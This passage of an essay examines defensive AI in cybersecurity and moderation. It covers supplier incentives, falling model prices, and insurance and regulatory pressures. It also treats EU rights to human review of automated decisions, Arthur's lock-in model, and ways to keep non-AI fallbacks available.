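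Another reply is that attackers can use other companies' models. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, criminals could switch to an open model such as Kimi K3, and defenders would still need protection. That is true of most fraud and phishing, which don't require the best model. It is less convincing for the hardest attacks, because only a few companies' models are good enough for them, so those companies' safeguards make a difference.

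Neither reply deals with the incentive itself, and a case from 2023 shows how it can work. Hackers linked to China broke into American government email accounts that Microsoft hosted. The State Department noticed because it paid extra for detailed activity logs, which customers on cheaper plans didn't get. Microsoft was in effect charging customers to find out whether its own service had been broken into. After criticism from officials and politicians, it agreed to give the logs to more customers at no extra cost.

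A fair test of an AI company is whether it takes steps that make its own defensive products less necessary. Anthropic's limits on Mythos meet that test, at least in part, as does its funding for open-source repairs. X failed to make a product safer when it responded slowly to the abuse of Grok, though it wasn't selling the victims a defence. But unlike British banks, AI companies don't have to refund victims when somebody misuses their service, so they mostly risk their reputations.

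### Rivals, open models and falling prices

A supplier that turns customers away gives its rivals a chance to win them. In May, OpenAI gave nine major British banks, including Lloyds, HSBC and Nationwide, access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model while they were shut out of Anthropic's Mythos, according to FStech's *UK banks gain access to OpenAI cybersecurity tool*. OpenAI also offered European banks access to GPT-5.5, which Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* describes as a close but not identical replacement for Mythos. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the American bank BNY was already testing both companies' models in April.

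Competition between American companies doesn't protect a foreign bank from the American government, which also controlled the first release of GPT-5.6. Harriet Rees, an executive at Starling Bank who advises the British government, told Seers that Britain should build its own models and form relationships with AI companies in countries such as France and China. Her fellow adviser Rohit Dhawan suggested that Britain could designate AI companies as critical suppliers to the financial sector, as it had just done with four American cloud companies. Financial regulators could then oversee the AI companies. This could make them more reliable, but it couldn't force them to break American law.

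Open models limit how long any company can exploit a lead. If they trail the best closed models by four to six months, as AISI estimated, a defender who can't get a closed model has to wait about that long for a similar open one, which attackers get at the same time.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the $375 scan would cost about $130 after five months and $29 after a year. The estimate comes from general tests of ability, so the cost of security work might not fall at exactly that rate.

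Falling prices for older models help some defenders more than others. Sorting alerts or reading invoices doesn't get much harder each year, so a company can do it with last year's model at a fraction of the price and choose among many suppliers. A software maker that searches its code for flaws has to keep up with the newest models attackers use, so it keeps paying for the best models available, which only a few companies sell.

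When an AI model becomes cheaper to run, a security company that uses it can keep the savings unless its customers are able to leave. A hospital that signs a one-year contract and keeps its own copy of its security records can ask for a lower price each year or switch vendors, while one that signs for five years will probably still be paying the first year's price in the fifth.

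## Whether non-AI alternatives are being closed off

An alternative is foreclosed when a buyer who wants it can no longer get it. A hospital that signs a five-year contract for an AI tool can switch when the contract ends if an alternative is still available. An alternative can be unpopular without being foreclosed. Hardly anyone writes on a typewriter now, but a student who wants one can easily buy it second-hand. A higher price forecloses an alternative only if the buyer can't pay it.

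One test is whether an institution that wanted the non-AI route could afford it and adopt it within a year. A year leaves time to find money and to hire and train people. The telephone rule passes because a firm can introduce it this week. Supervised exams pass for a single course, and the universities that dropped their detectors carried on teaching. Redesigning every degree may take longer than a year, so missing the deadline by a few months shouldn't count for much.

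Some non-AI alternatives fail the test because they were never available, so they don't count as having been closed off. A bank could never have checked ten million card payments a day by hand, and TikTok never had 720,000 moderators.

The answer also depends on the institution's budget. Security budgets grew 5% on average in 2026, but the median budget didn't grow at all, and average growth among government and non-profit bodies was 1% (Hinton, 2026, *AI Security Spending Takes Priority. Most Budgets Stay Flat Or Shrink*). A large bank that gives up an AI tool can pay people to do some of the work, but a town council probably can't.

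### Insurance, audits and contracts

An insurer can close off an alternative by refusing to cover companies that choose it. Consilien's *Cyber Insurance Requirements* (2026) lists what insurers now want: a second proof of identity at login, endpoint detection and response (EDR) on every computer, tested backups that nobody can alter, a written incident plan, and staff training. Companies must also prove that each measure was working on the day of the loss. Consilien sells IT services, so it has a reason to make the demands sound strict.

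Of the security controls insurers ask for, only endpoint detection and response (EDR), which watches each computer for signs of an intruder, normally contains AI. Insurers don't require AI itself, but most leading EDR products, including CrowdStrike's Falcon, use machine learning. A firm that wants insurance may therefore be unable to rely on a well-designed network alone, even if its engineers think that would be enough. It can still build such a network, and the insurer will require parts of it.

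Insurers have also spread non-AI defences. *Insurers Made MFA Standard. Now They Need To Ask Which Kind* (Hinton, 2026) reports that between 90% and 100% of companies that fill in the insurance broker Marsh's questionnaire now say they require a second proof of identity. It also describes a manufacturer that required one but still lost £150,000, because it accepted codes sent by text message and an attacker intercepted them. The insurer Travelers blamed the weak login method and the lack of a separate check on payments, both of which can be fixed without AI.

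Beyond EDR, there is little sign that insurers demand defensive AI. In November, the security company PortSwigger launched AI agents that test a customer's websites for flaws. *AI Agents Now Run Pentests On Their Own* (Hinton, 2026) reports that, as far as the company knows, the question of insurance hasn't come up. The consultancy Tevora describes insurers' questions about AI, which concern how a company controls its own use of it. Delinea's *Cyber insurance coverage requirements for 2026* (2026) even reports that insurers are reassessing AI security products and adding exclusions.

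Regulators mostly ask for results or for broad types of tool. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity encourages governments to promote AI for detecting attacks, but the measures it requires of companies, such as backups and incident handling, don't include AI. New York's financial regulator has required the largest firms to run endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools since May 2025, unless a firm's security chief approves an equivalent in writing.

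The card industry's security standard, which shops accept in their payment contracts, no longer lets them rely on manual reviews to protect their public websites. A shop could previously either have specialists review its site at least once a year or install a tool that blocks attacks automatically. Since the end of March 2025, only the automatic tool has met the standard requirement. The tool can be a filter that follows fixed rules, so the change didn't make AI compulsory. A large retailer can still persuade an assessor that it reaches the same goal in another way, but a small one that fills in the self-assessment form can't. Many small shops avoid the requirement by sending customers to a payment company's page.

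### Shrinking provision

British banks have closed more than 6,000 branches since 2015, according to the consumer group Which?. The scheme in which counter staff call the police about suspected scams depends on those branches. No bank could rebuild a national network within a year, so this route fails the test for many customers. But the branches closed mostly because customers moved to banking apps, not because banks bought better fraud detection. Banks also share some new premises, called banking hubs, and a bank without branches can still phone a customer before releasing a payment.

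Exam space is easier to recover because a university can hire a sports hall or an exhibition centre, though this would be harder if many universities wanted the same halls in the same fortnight. Supplies also return when people want them. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that sales of blue books, the paper booklets in which American students write exam answers, had risen 80% in two years at Berkeley's student shop.

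Trained reviewers are somewhere in between. Even after the cuts at TikTok and Meta, a rich platform could probably hire and train replacements within a year, at least for widely spoken languages, and could poach some from competitors. That gets harder if every platform cuts at once and the outsourcing companies close their offices. Nobody seems to count how many trained moderators remain in each language, so a shortage might go unnoticed until a platform tried to hire.

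### Products without a manual route

A supplier can remove a manual option from its product without asking anyone. In March, Meta marked for deletion the accounts of Camille Hanson and her husband, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. She appealed, and a week later Meta refused, telling her, "You cannot request another review of this decision" (Constantin, 2026, *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*). More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to let a human review appeals. Meta said that its older tools had made the five bans reporters asked about, and that its new ones make fewer mistakes. Even if they do, that doesn't help the people they still ban by mistake.

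In June, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on disputed moderation decisions, raised "due process concerns" about account bans (Bell, 2026, *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*).

Professional security tools seem less likely to lose their manual options. PortSwigger sells its agents alongside Burp Suite, which testers have long used by hand, and its customers set limits on the agents' work. Security teams would presumably complain if a supplier took their controls away, and they could buy something else. Hanson had no such power because she isn't Meta's customer for moderation. Manual options are therefore most at risk where the person who needs one didn't choose the tool.

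### Could it become negligent not to use AI?

Courts can also make an old practice too risky to continue. In the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm. Neither had a working radio, with which it would have received a weather warning. Most tugs then had no radio, but the court still held the owners liable, reasoning that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

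The judge, Learned Hand, later expressed this reasoning as a formula, under which a defendant is careless if the precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a firm has a 10% chance each year of losing £200,000 of its clients' money to a fake invoice, and an AI filter would halve that chance. The filter would prevent £10,000 of expected loss a year, so a firm that refuses to pay £2,000 a year for it looks careless. If the firm already has a call-back rule that reduces the chance to 1%, the filter would prevent only £1,000 of expected loss, and refusing it is reasonable. On this reasoning, falling AI prices put legal pressure on firms with weak defences, but a firm with a good non-AI defence can justify not buying the AI.

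No well-known ruling has found a defender negligent for failing to use AI. An American appeal court came close to the subject in *Patco v. People's United Bank* (2012), but it faulted the bank partly for a lack of human review. Thieves made about $589,000 in payments from a building firm's account over several days, and the bank blocked or recovered about $243,000. The bank's detection software had scored the payments as unusually risky, but nobody at the bank looked at the scores or rang the customer. The court found the bank's security commercially unreasonable.

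### Rights to a human decision

EU law requires some human involvement when users challenge moderation decisions. Under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, platforms must let users complain about these decisions, and must decide the complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and not by automated means alone. The supervision requirement doesn't cover the original decision, and "supervision" may not require a person to read every complaint.

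Platforms could afford to have people read every appeal. Users appealed about 165 million decisions in the law's first two years. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take nearly 14 million hours, or roughly 4,000 full-time reviewers across all the platforms over those two years. TikTok alone has almost that many moderators for the EU. Human review of appeals therefore easily passes the one-year test for companies of this size, unlike the search for harmful posts.

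Outside auditors are fairly satisfied with compliance. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 large services, and 90% of the auditors' opinions on human supervision of complaints were positive without reservation. Platforms did worse at promptly telling people the result, and the share of negative opinions on this rose from 15% to 24%. Auditors declined to give an overall opinion on Facebook and Instagram because of the Commission's open investigations, so the audits are least informative about two of the platforms that users complain about most.

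Reports from users and campaigners are much less reassuring. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) describes a journalist in Berlin who followed Meta's link to appeal against a ban and read that the company was already checking his documents, although he hadn't sent any. Meta had said that people would keep a key role in appeals over disabled accounts, but it didn't answer when Ströbele Romero asked whether it guarantees human oversight of these appeals. The campaign group HateAid (2025) found that processing times at TikTok and X were so uniform that it suspects large-scale automation, which the platforms hadn't labelled as the law requires.

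People in the EU can take a dispute with a platform to an outside body, but that body depends on the platform's cooperation. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 10,200 decisions in the year to March 2026. In 72% of them the platform never supplied the disputed content, so the centre found for the user by default. Its decisions aren't binding, and a default win often changes nothing. The centre also received more than 5,000 eligible cases about account bans but could examine fewer than 150. It disagreed with the platform in 35% of those. If the same share held for all 5,000, about 1,750 bans would have been wrong, though the cases that platforms chose to document may not be typical. Glismann (2026), in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*, reports that civil society groups won more than 1,000 decisions about hate speech, and that the centre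 knows of only a handful that platforms carried out.

On 30 November 2026 the Commission made a set of Meta's promises legally binding. Within four months, Meta must let people who complain about a moderation decision explain their case in a text box and attach up to three files. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, reports that the Commission doesn't regard the deal as a finding that Meta complies with all the rules on reporting content, and has no other case open on Meta's complaints system. The change will help little if nobody reads what people submit, and Martha Dimitratou of the monitoring group Repro Uncensored wants Meta to explain who will look at the files and how much of the checking a machine will do.

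The second protection is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company may still make such decisions if a contract makes them necessary, a law allows them or the person has explicitly agreed. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human review the decision.

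Courts have sometimes enforced the rules on automated decisions. Uber dismissed several drivers after its systems flagged them for fraud, and said its staff had reviewed the cases. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic, so the dismissals counted as automated decisions. The drivers still had to sue, and the dispute took years. The EU's top court ruled the same year that a credit score can be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, and the same reasoning could apply to fraud scores.

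This protection may weaken. In November 2025 the Commission proposed letting companies automate a decision needed for a contract even where a person could have made it. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), governments agreed their position on the wider package in October 2026. Negotiations with the European Parliament are next.

### Who bears the cost

Small organisations suffer most from losing access to human support because they often have only one channel. PRAZZLE Arts, a platform for artists run from Hamburg, lost its Instagram page. Its founder says the work of thousands of people was lost with it. Some festivals stopped answering the platform's messages. The founder paid for Meta's Verified subscriptions to reach human support, spoke to a person once, and got no help. A large advertiser would probably have had a contact at Meta.

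People without a recent phone lose out when banks and employers move their checks into apps. Non-AI defences can exclude them too, since a passkey needs a fairly modern device, though a separate security key is a cheap substitute. Both AI and non-AI checks can also exclude disabled people. A blind customer may struggle to hold their face in the frame for an automated identity check, and a deaf customer can't use an ordinary call-back. Removing either option hurts the people who depend on it, so a bank that wants to serve everyone needs to offer more than one.

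### Arthur's model of lock-in

The alternatives above mostly disappeared because somebody decided to stop paying for them. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), by the economist Brian Arthur, describes how an alternative can disappear without such a decision. In its model, adopters arrive in random order and each chooses between two technologies. Half prefer one and half the other, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it.

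Suppose firms choose between AI detection and a structural defence one at a time, in random order. Half of them value detection at 10 and the structural defence at 6, and the other half the reverse. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value. At first every firm follows its own preference. But once detection is five adopters ahead, a firm that would have preferred the structural defence gets 6 + 5 = 11 from detection against 10, so every later firm chooses detection. The same happens in reverse if the structural defence gets five ahead. One of them is certain to get that lead eventually, after 25 firms on average. If each adopter adds only 0.1, the necessary lead is 41, which takes about 1,700 firms on average. If earlier adopters add nothing, both technologies stay in use.

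Firms can settle on the worse technology. Suppose detection is initially worth 10 to every firm and gains 1 for every ten adopters, while the structural defence is initially worth 4 and gains 3 for every ten. The first firm chooses detection, and so does every firm after it. After 100 firms have adopted it, detection is worth 20, but the structural defence would have been worth 34 if those firms had chosen it instead.

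Some defensive AI fits Arthur's model. A spam filter or fraud detector improves as its supplier gains customers, and a firm has more reason to adopt one when its neighbours already have, because attacks shift towards firms without it. Suppliers can also speed up adoption by giving early customers a discount, which Arthur's simplest version leaves out. Email is probably the closest match, because people who ran their own servers found it harder to reach everyone else once most mailboxes belonged to a few providers.

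Other uses of AI don't fit the idea of increasing returns well. Popularity can make a detector worse, because makers of tools that disguise AI-written text gain most by beating the detector that most universities use. The price of AI has fallen mainly because models in general have improved, which would have happened without any particular hospital's purchase. Non-AI defences can also have increasing returns. Passkeys become more useful as more websites accept them, and copied cards became less useful to thieves as more shops installed chip terminals.

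Adopters in Arthur's model also choose once and can't have both technologies. But universities have cancelled AI detectors after buying them, and banks use card chips and AI screening together. A defender that keeps both defences can't lock itself out of either, so the decision to drop the older one matters more than the decision to buy the new one.

### Keeping alternatives open

Exit terms are the most common way to keep alternatives open. Since January 2025, an EU regulation on financial-sector resilience has required banks and insurers to have tested plans for leaving the technology suppliers that their critical functions depend on. It is too early to say how well these plans work when a firm actually leaves a supplier. They do more to prevent dependence on a single supplier than to preserve non-AI alternatives, because a bank could comply by planning to switch to another AI supplier.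 A contract that lets the buyer keep its records and practise working without the tool does more to preserve the non-AI option.

A manual fallback needs practice. *Adopted, Not Rehearsed* (Hinton, 2026) reports a survey by the professional association ISACA, which found that 87% of security teams used AI, 64% had never rehearsed an incident involving AI, and 8% did so regularly. Losing the tool is only one such incident, so even fewer teams may have practised for it. IBM's 2022 survey found that breaches cost $2.66 million less on average at companies with a response team and a tested plan than at companies with neither. Well-run companies are more likely to test their plans, so practice probably explains only part of the difference.

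Skills can return after a gap if somebody still knows how to teach them. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in 2006 and started again in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could disrupt GPS. A few hours of lessons were enough for the basics, but an institution couldn't restore a fraud investigator's experience that quickly.

Buyers, insurers and regulators can also ask for an outcome without naming a product. The manufacturer that lost £150,000 could truthfully have told an insurer that it required a second proof of identity. A better question would have been whether someone who tricked an employee out of a login code could still move money. A security key, a call-back rule or an AI filter might each be part of a good answer, so the company could choose its own defences.

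Britain's refund rule for scam victims is the best available evidence for regulating outcomes instead of requiring particular tools, since payment firms that could choose their own methods added non-AI measures as well as more monitoring. The weakness of this approach is that outcomes are harder to check than purchases. An auditor can quickly see whether a company has installed EDR, but needs a realistic test to learn whether an intruder could reach the payroll.
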